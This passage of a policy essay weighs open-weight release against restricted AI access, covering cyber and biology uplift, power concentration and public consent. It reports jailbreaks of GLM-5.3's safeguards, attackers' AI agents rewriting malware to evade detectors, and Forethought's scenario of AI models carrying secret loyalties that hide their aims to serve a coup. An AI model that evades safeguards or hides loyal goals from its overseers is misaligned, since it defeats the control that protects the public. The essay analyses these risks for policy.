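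The ranking also depends on how beneficial open weights are. Commey assumes that they bring larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access does, and varies only the size of that advantage. Controlled access won 31.5% of combinations when the advantage was smallest and 6.5% when it was largest. A critic who doubts that the advantage exists would get a different ranking.

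The simulation represents irreversible harm as a single expected loss, which the analyst has to supply. Someone who thinks that a biology model carries even a small chance of causing a pandemic could set that loss high enough that controlled access always gives the better result, and the simulation can't show whether they are right.

Commey lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure before using such a model for a real decision, including the harm from people who would attack only if a model were freely available and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Until then, a developer who claims that withholding a model gains time should at least say which groups it delays, what substitutes each group could get, and which defences will be ready by when. Commey also says the developer should reconsider the decision if a comparable foreign model appears, running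 costs fall sharply or the promised defences fail to arrive.

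## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Withholding a model matters much less if people would use it mainly to protect themselves. The signatories of the July open letter expected that they would, while Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side benefits more.

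Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the dispute over releasing GPT-2. Researchers who published similar models had borrowed an argument from computer security, that attackers will get the knowledge anyway and defenders need it to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was often true of software flaws, but that AI researchers could not assume it was true of their own work.

### What tips the balance

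Attackers gain from a publication only if they have the skill to use the knowledge in it and would not have had that knowledge otherwise. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a discovery but not to make it. The same conditions apply to defenders, who also need people to work on a solution, a solution that works, and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research, which someone has to read, understand and apply. An AI agent can do much of that work, so access can now help attackers with much less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up attacks on multiple victims. According to the company, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

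Developers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or already has. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore this argument and ask what decision the developer would want the whole field to make. That rule guards against small risks building up, which an assessment of marginal risk can miss.

The table applies the main factors to software and biology.

| Factor | Software flaws | New pathogens |
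|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws to find | Less often, because few people have the training |
| Can attackers use it? | Increasingly, because AI agents can carry out much of an attack | Only with laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes none, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine |
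| How hard is it to spread the solution? | Easy where programs update themselves, hard for old or custom systems | Hard, because people need doses, protective equipment or cleaner air |

Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch than code. They cited criminals who exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, faking a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, which could still outweigh that harm.

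### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. These flaws were already in the programs before anyone reported them, so a newly recorded flaw is not necessarily bad news.

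Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed, so the number exploited rises with the number recorded. If the share holds for this year's discoveries, attackers will use about 1,400 of them, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025. But at the start of November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. The two accounts may count different things, or attackers may not have exploited the newest flaws yet.

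Organisations with large engineering teams are fixing security flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core that month.

Smaller projects have more trouble. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In a critical review of the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The ledger may miss some repairs, but even five times as many would leave most of the flaws open.

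AI has made software flaws easier to find, but someone still has to understand the program, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Until users install the repair, attackers can use the published version to locate the flaw, as GLM-5.3 demonstrated with Firefox. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "transferability" for how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used to attack.

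### The attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run an attack from one step to the next. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

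Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was nearly eight times as high as in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

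The figures don't show how many of these attackers used open models. The NCSC blames the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models, but it gives no split between the open models and the resellers. In Japan, many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but that doesn't establish which models the attackers used. The British rise began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so the open model may have contributed, but the frameworks and the resellers could also explain the rise.

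Attackers have used hosted models. Anthropic's misuse report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Suspected members of a criminal group called ShinyHunters stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that attackers could train AI systems against detectors in a similar way.

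Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, which nobody could have done if the attackers had been running downloaded models. But a developer can see misuse only on its own service, not on private copies, so public case reports will tend to overstate hosted models' share of the misuse.

### Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3

On 29 September Anthropic published its own assessment of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that the model could build working attacks by itself from beginning to end, as Mythos Preview could. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged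 that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, but outside testers also found the model capable. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models were still ahead. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a reason to worry about accidents as well as misuse.

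The safeguard figures are less informative than they look. They mostly concern people who could not retrain the model, because no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to a recent preprint cited in *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Despite Claude's perfect record in these tests, spies and criminals used older Claude models in real attacks. Anthropic found no such use of its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models, which suggests that strong safeguards help, although the company can report only what it detected.

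Z.ai's best argument is that GLM-5.3 has helped defenders. The company said it had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

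But Z.ai could have offered OpenVuln without publishing the weights, since a scanning service is a form of hosted access. Publishing the weights adds a benefit only for defenders who can't send their data outside, can't afford the hosted price, or find that hosted models refuse to help them, as Hugging Face did in July. Nobody has counted these defenders or the attackers who would have given up without GLM-5.3.

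### Who is ahead in cybersecurity

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. An attacker can let an agent run unattended and lose little if it fails, but the technology is not yet mature enough for a hospital to trust an agent to defend its network alone.

The same agency gives some reasons for optimism. It says that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The current frameworks also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. AI has mainly made old attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent may now find in minutes an unchanged password that attackers might once have missed for years.

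Defenders have less and less time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, however. After two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A browser company can patch that quickly, but a hospital that has to test each update on its scanners first probably can't.

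Wide access to these models already helps defenders who can repair their own software quickly, but it hurts the many organisations that can't. Many of these hold other people's medical and financial records. The balance could shift towards defence as the backlog of old flaws shrinks, because a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the patch. That would take years of repairs and updates, and attackers already have the tools.

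### Why a vaccine takes longer than a pathogen

Scientists developed the COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. By then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people by official counts, and most of the world was still waiting for a dose.

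Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days out of eleven months, so even a perfect AI designer could have saved at most two days. Clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution took the rest. AI may speed these up, but volunteers still need weeks to develop immunity, and nurses still have to give the injections.

Defenders have to prove that a vaccine is safe and persuade people to take it, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. Making a pathogen can also cost far less than defending against one. *Science* reported in 2017 that a small team of Canadian virologists had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. The American government spent more than $10 billion on its COVID-19 vaccine programme. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that defence against a pandemic virus is "a multi-year operational task in the best case", whereas a capable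 enough model might help somebody weaponise one quickly.

The Canadian team were experts, and the scarcity of such people has been one of the main protections against biological attack. Whether AI weakens that protection depends on how much it helps people without their training.

### What AI adds for a novice

The two experiments from early 2024 that found no significant help from AI are out of date because they tested models several generations old. Later written tests gave a different result. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, but the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards.

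*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted using only the internet. About 90% of the novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the hosted models' safeguards.

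Answering questions is easier than making things work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on tasks that together model a way of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

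This trial is the best evidence that the need for laboratory skill still protects us, but it can't show that AI gives no help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.6 times.

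The participants also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well over a year old. On written tests, AI went from providing no significant benefit to providing a large one in about two years. The tests differed, so this isn't a clean trend, and AI's help with hands-on work may improve more slowly. But a developer should not rely on a null result from 2025 when deciding whether to publish the weights of a much stronger biology model.

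### Building defences on purpose

Neither balance is fixed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. His examples include better air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, and more secure software and hardware.

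Buterin's reason is political as well as practical. He thinks people need a strong authority to protect them when attack is easy, but can stay both safe and free when defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, which was hard to conquer because of its mountains and has kept an unusually decentralised government. If he is right, air filters and secure software would let a society share more technology without the mass surveillance Bostrom discusses. OpenAI's resilience programme is based on a similar hope.

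The pandemic defences on Buterin's list, like those OpenAI wants, can be in place before an attack, which avoids the main weakness of vaccines. The difficulty is paying for air filters in schools, offices and trains before anyone needs them.

Some biological defences can be patched like software. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to spot dangerous sequences. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that proteins redesigned by AI could evade these programs. Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with the screening companies on a patch, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Shevlane and Dafoe considered such quick, central fixes typical of software, but this one protects only against people who order from a company that screens.

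Defensive work has produced the most results so far in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders in Project Glasswing have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and the repairs at Microsoft and in Linux are already protecting users. In biology, much of the promised defence still consists of research, pilot projects and grants. OpenAI's foundation was preparing to give about $130 million for resilience of all kinds, roughly 1% of what the American government spent on COVID-19 vaccines.

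Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, doubts that defence will always be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered what to do if superintelligence came within a few years. He suggested making users, developers and others liable for harm and, if that looked inadequate, creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He therefore treats defensive acceleration as compatible with slowing AI down.

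### Who needs the tool in order to defend

Software and biology also differ in how many defenders need access. Hundreds of thousands of organisations and programmers maintain software, and a list of a few hundred vetted partners leaves out nearly all of them. Broad access adds many of these defenders, but also many attackers. For the strongest hacking models, hosted access with good monitoring seems the better default, because it can reach most defenders and still lets the developer cut off attackers it detects. Publishing weights is easier to justify for models that are good at finding and repairing flaws but poor at building attacks, especially once maintainers have had time to use them.

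In biology, a member of the public gains no protection from having a model that could help make a virus. The people who design vaccines, run disease surveillance and screen DNA orders work mostly for companies, universities and health agencies that a developer can identify. Broad access to such a model would therefore add many possible attackers and few defenders. Vetting users would exclude fewer defenders here than in cybersecurity, provided that it also admits capable laboratories in poorer countries, which may see an outbreak first.

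## Whether wide access spreads power, and who consents to the harm

Altman accepts harm from wide use in order to spread control over AI. If access does not spread control, society still bears the harm but gets only a useful product in return. A useful product can be worth a good deal of harm, as cars are, but the danger of tyranny would no longer be a reason for release.

### What a user controls

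The table compares a chatbot account and a downloaded model with a vote on rules that bind every AI company.

| Question | Hosted access | Open weights | A vote over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | The provider | The weights are usually free, but suppliers of chips and rented machines set the cost of running them | Voters could cap prices or pay for public access |
| Who changes the model? | The provider | The user, for one copy | Voters could set requirements for every developer |
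| Who sees the user's data? | The provider | The user, and perhaps a cloud company | Voters could limit what companies keep |
| Who can withdraw access? | The provider or a government | Nobody, for copies on the user's own machine | A legislature, within the law |
| Who owns the computing power? | The provider or its supplier | The user for small models, usually a cloud company for the largest | The same companies, unless voters fund public machines |

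Hosted access gives people some power in their own affairs. A tenant who can get a decent legal letter free is in a slightly better position against a landlord. But hosted access gives users almost no power over the model. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) compares large AI systems to nuclear power because only powerful organisations can build and operate them. Rehak writes that companies lease access to users, but "the control remains with the owner".

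Customers have some power over AI providers because they can protest, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, or go elsewhere. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed one on an index of ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but if its figures are roughly right, a provider that charges too much or treats users badly risks losing them.

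Providers also have influence that customers can't easily see. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If a company changed how its chatbot describes a candidate, it would change the answer for all its users at once.

A person who downloads a model escapes this kind of control, and a community that builds its own model gains more. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them, so their power comes partly from limiting what outsiders may do. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data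 and training code.

Most people who download a company's model have less independence than that, because they can adapt the model but can't rebuild it without information about its training data. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Someone who downloads a model has nearly complete control of one copy, while a voter has a tiny say in the rules that cover everyone's copies. For most everyday purposes, control of the copy is more useful. But a law can also restrict what a company does with models it never releases, which public access to other models can't do, though users in other countries have no say in that law.

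### Who owns the machines

In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an essay for the news site Truthout, Scott (2026) argues that the July letter defending open weights and the employees' petition for a way to slow development both lead to a "two-tier arrangement", though they look like opposites. In this arrangement, AI spreads through society while a few companies keep the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, which leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the market for cloud computing.

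The cost of the machines explains much of this concentration. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would cost about $1.6 million at early 2025 prices. Training a frontier model costs far more. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Data centres could cost hundreds of billions.

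Suppose a company and a citizen have the same model, but the company can run a million copies and the citizen can run ten. They have equal access, but the company has 100,000 times as many artificial workers. Data creates a similar gap. A government agency can connect an open model to its records on millions of people, as Scott points out, and use it to monitor and classify them. Few of those people have comparable data, so the open model may strengthen the agency more than the people it monitors.

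Renting machines from competing cloud companies is still better than depending on a single AI provider, because a customer can move an open model from one cloud company to another. Open weights therefore spread some power, mainly among organisations that can afford to run them. Scott objects that open weights do not put the infrastructure under public, community or worker control. But public control would have to be divided among several bodies, because a single government project that owned all the machines could be at least as dangerous as a few companies owning them.

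### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and political strategy. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can obstruct a coup by refusing, but advanced AI could make them unnecessary.

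The simplest way is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. A president who replaced soldiers with robots could insist, as commander-in-chief, that they obey presidential orders, and the robots might then follow an illegal one. The president would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

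AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If AI did most of a company's research, its chief executive could order the systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems the army buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. But in 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

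The third danger, exclusive access, is the most relevant to Altman's argument. A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to hack military robots, build weapons without human staff who might report it, or plan a more traditional seizure of power. They would have a respectable reason for restricting access, because a system that excels at hacking is too dangerous to give to everyone. Developers already use models internally for months before release. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage.

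The study's remedies include both wider access and closer oversight, and the mix depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access | Who should oversee its use |
|---|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Several independent groups, especially if access is limited |
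| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | Several parties, who check that early users repair flaws instead of exploiting them |
| AI research | Employees from many teams, auditors and government safety institutes | Reviewers who examine records of use; several people approve the riskiest work |
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, never a private company acting alone | Several government bodies, including the legislature |

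Only the first row comes close to giving AI to everyone. For the more dangerous capabilities, the aim is for several institutions to have access to the same tools and watch each other. Forethought also warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few groups still control the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

Many of the other remedies do not widen access. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They would also let independent auditors search the systems for secret loyalties, and disclose what their internal models can do. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person could command enough autonomous weapons to take over a country.

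Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk "alarmingly high", but their case rests on scenarios about systems far more capable than those of 2025. They also admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Still, they explain in some detail how AI could produce the tyranny that Altman fears, which he has not done. Their analysis strengthens his warning about concentrated control but weakens the case for wide access as the cure. A public subscription to an older model would do little to stop an executive with a secretly loyal army, whereas legislators and auditors who could inspect the executive's systems would have a better chance.

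### More hands, different risks

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a related problem. If developers learn to make a superhuman AI reliably do what its operators want, the AI is less likely to seize power for itself. But it also becomes a better tool for an operator who wants to seize power, because an AI that nobody could control would be of little use to such a person.

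Publishing the weights of such a system would make it harder for a few people to monopolise it, but more people could misuse it, and nobody could ensure that every copy kept its safety training. Keeping the weights private would reduce those risks but concentrate power, which is itself a major cause of catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not claim to know which effect is larger.

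Whether wide access spreads power probably depends on whether having the same tool protects a person against somebody else's use of it. If a president has a superhuman political adviser, an opposition party with an equally good adviser can expose the president's plans and campaign against them. Wide access to such advisers therefore makes domination harder, but access to a model that can design pathogens doesn't protect people from a pathogen that someone else designs with it.

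Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for measures that would reduce both kinds of risk. If developers raced each other less, they would have more time for safety work. Outside assessment before release, legal liability for harm and identity checks on customers could also help. Governments can adopt these measures without first settling whether AI is safer in a few hands or many.

### The people nobody asked

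In the 1950s American parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a science kit that contained uranium. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, use the kit to show that wider access to something is not always good. They argue that democracy matters because it gives people a fair, free and equal way to decide questions of public concern together. By that standard, a company that sells AI to everybody has made a business decision rather than a democratic one. People can choose not to buy the product, but that doesn't protect them from the consequences of other people using it.

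Torres (2026) makes the accusation more bluntly in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, writing that companies are deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Users who accept a chatbot's terms can consent only to their own risks, not to those of a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack.

People who never use AI can also suffer from ordinary, approved uses. Scott cites a report by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, on false face-recognition matches. Black people accounted for at least 8 of 10 known wrongful arrests that followed such matches. Face-recognition systems differ from the chatbots in this debate, but the people arrested had no more say over them than non-users have over chatbots.

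The objection would be too strict if it required every affected person to agree, because one person could then block any new technology. Pedestrians never individually agreed to cars. Instead, elected legislatures set speed limits, required drivers to carry insurance and kept the power to change the rules. Parts of AI policy already work like this, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on companion chatbots. The critics have a stronger case about the most dangerous models, because no legislature has openly decided how large a risk of irreversible harm a developer may impose on everyone else.

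OpenAI accepts much of this in principle, since it called for democratic decisions about AI in its April 2026 principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have also helped fund experiments in public input. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot in one such experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. Acosta-Navas and colleagues call such projects promising. But if a company can ignore the result, the project is a consultation, which gives the public much less power than a binding vote.

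Publishing weights raises a further problem of consent. Because nobody can undo the release, it also decides for later voters.

### What the polls can settle

In a poll that Labow reports, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

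That is good evidence against any claim that the American public has endorsed the present pace. In the sample, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. The Republican majority is less certain because the margin of error is wider for a smaller group. It would be about 5 points if Republicans made up a third of the sample.

But the question was about the speed of development, while Altman's argument is about who should have the results. Someone could want companies to build new models more slowly and still want everyone to have access to the existing ones. Respondents also didn't have to choose between more misuse and more concentrated power, which is the choice Altman says people face. And a poll of Americans doesn't measure the views of people in other countries, who use the same models and share many of the risks.

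Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent. Respondents answer without hearing the evidence or having to live with a binding result, and a majority that approves still has a duty to protect the minority. Polls are more useful for showing where a government or company has no mandate than for giving it one.

The same poll complicates the case for giving politicians control of AI, because many people seem to want public control without trusting the politicians who would exercise it. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31% approved of President Trump's approach.

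### The defenders' reply

Defenders of wide access can answer that people consent every day by using these systems. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and most of them chose to open an account. Their use is evidence that a poll doesn't provide, because they spend time and often money on the product. A regulator who took it away would also impose a loss on people without asking them.

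That is a strong reply to anyone who says companies have forced AI on an unwilling public, but a much weaker defence of harm to others. Millions of people choose to drive every day and also support speed limits, because they want to travel without being hit. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it or their competitors use it. Their use shows that they would rather have the tool than fall behind, but they may still want everyone to slow down.

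The defenders' better argument is that waiting for consent leaves the decision, and the advantage, with insiders. Collective decisions take years, and the developer can go on using its model in the meantime. People living under authoritarian governments might wait forever. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism".

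That overstates what a model can do against a state with police, informants and far more computing power. But a dissident who can run a small model privately has a tool that a foreign company or a local censor cannot easily take away. Requiring collective consent in such a country would mean asking the ruler for permission.

Where elections work, the public can decide how developers use their models internally as well as whether they release them. A legislature could require a developer to disclose its strongest unreleased models and give auditors, safety institutes and members of all major parties access while the debate over release continues, much as Forethought proposes. The public would still have to wait for the model, but the developer's executives would not be the only people with access in the meantime.

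## How to weigh frequent small harms against rare irreversible ones

Two people can agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about how widely to share it, because much of the dispute is about events that have not happened. An invented example, with arbitrary units and numbers that are not estimates, helps show where they disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose a society can either give everyone access to its best AI models or limit them to vetted users. Each policy has these effects in an ordinary year:

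| Effect per year (invented) | Broad access | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 100 | 40 |
| Ordinary harms, such as fraud and bad advice | 10 | 2 |
| Balance before catastrophes | 90 | 38 |

Broad access is ahead by 52. Now suppose that any catastrophe, whether an engineered pandemic, an AI system that escapes control or a permanent tyranny, counts as a loss of 10,000. The usual way to compare the policies is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Broad access then comes out ahead unless it raises the total yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.52 percentage points, because an increase of that size adds an expected loss of 52 per year.

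Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Added accident and misuse risk that broad access can bear, in points per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Ordinary harms double under both policies | 0.44 |
| Vetted users produce benefits of 70 instead of 40 | 0.22 |
| A catastrophe costs 100,000 | 0.052 |
| Broad access also cuts the chance of tyranny by 0.3 points | 0.82 |

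Doubling the ordinary harms makes little difference to the comparison. How much good vetted users could do if the public had no access matters more, and how bad a catastrophe would be matters most.

The last row expresses Altman's argument in numbers: if sharing AI makes tyranny less likely, society can accept more risk of accidents and misuse in return. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the estimated size of that effect can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two people agree that broad access adds 0.7 points of accident and misuse risk. One thinks it cuts the risk of tyranny by 0.3 points, so total risk rises by 0.4 points and broad access is the better choice. The other thinks it cuts that risk by only 0.1 points, so total risk rises by 0.6 points and restriction is better.

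Nobody has measured either probability. Commey's simulation had the same gap, since the analyst has to supply the expected irreversible loss. Filling it through experience would take far too long. A society would need about 575 years without a catastrophe to rule out a constant yearly risk of 0.52% with 95% confidence. At that level of risk, the chance of going four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, is 98%.

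The example also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny is twice as bad as the others would count the 0.3-point cut as worth 60 instead of 30, and would accept broad access even if it added as much as 1.12 points of other risks.

The numbers should also differ between models. Few people would gain from running a model that designs viruses, and it would do little to protect them from a tyrant. If broad access to that model brought only 5 more units of benefit than restriction in an ordinary year, it would justify at most 0.05 points of added risk.

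### Precaution against which catastrophe?

When nobody knows the probabilities, one response is to rely on them less. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argued that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And risk, where we can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where we can't.

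The first two reasons are compatible with expected value, because they are about avoiding mistakes in calculating it. Only the point about uncertainty is a reason to use another rule. The best-known alternative is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

Both safety advocates and Altman can use Sunstein's principle. Safety advocates can point to a pandemic that began with a published biology model, and Altman to permanent tyranny. Each would be a catastrophe of unknown probability, and trying to prevent either has immediate drawbacks: restricting the model has its own, and sharing AI to prevent tyranny leads to fraud and cyberattacks. Howard's argument against licensing has the same form.

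Comparing worst outcomes doesn't settle whether to restrict AI or make it widely available, because either policy could lead to loss of control over AI or to tyranny. Under restriction, a state could train a dangerous model in secret and then lose control of it. Broad access could lead to tyranny if, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests, only mass surveillance could prevent individuals from causing devastation.

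Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, had already identified this problem in stronger versions of the principle, which require regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He rejected them because they lead "in no directions at all". Regulating and failing to regulate both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

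The principle is more useful for choosing between precautions than for choosing between access and restriction. Air filters reduce the harm from a pandemic without giving anyone control of AI, and audits for secret loyalties in military AI systems make a coup harder without helping anyone build a virus. People who fear tyranny and people who fear pandemics can support both measures without agreeing on how likely each danger is, although they may disagree about how much to spend.

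### The value of being able to change course

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a different reason for caution. The owner of a wild valley who leaves it alone for now can still build on it later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on. Preserving the valley therefore has extra value whenever the owner may later learn more about what it is worth, even if the owner isn't averse to risk.

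The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that publishing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 80 if it is dangerous. Publishing today then has an expected value of 10. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal which kind of model it is, but would reduce the benefits by 10 if it is safe. The developer could then publish the model only if it was safe, and the expected value of waiting would be half of 90, or 45.

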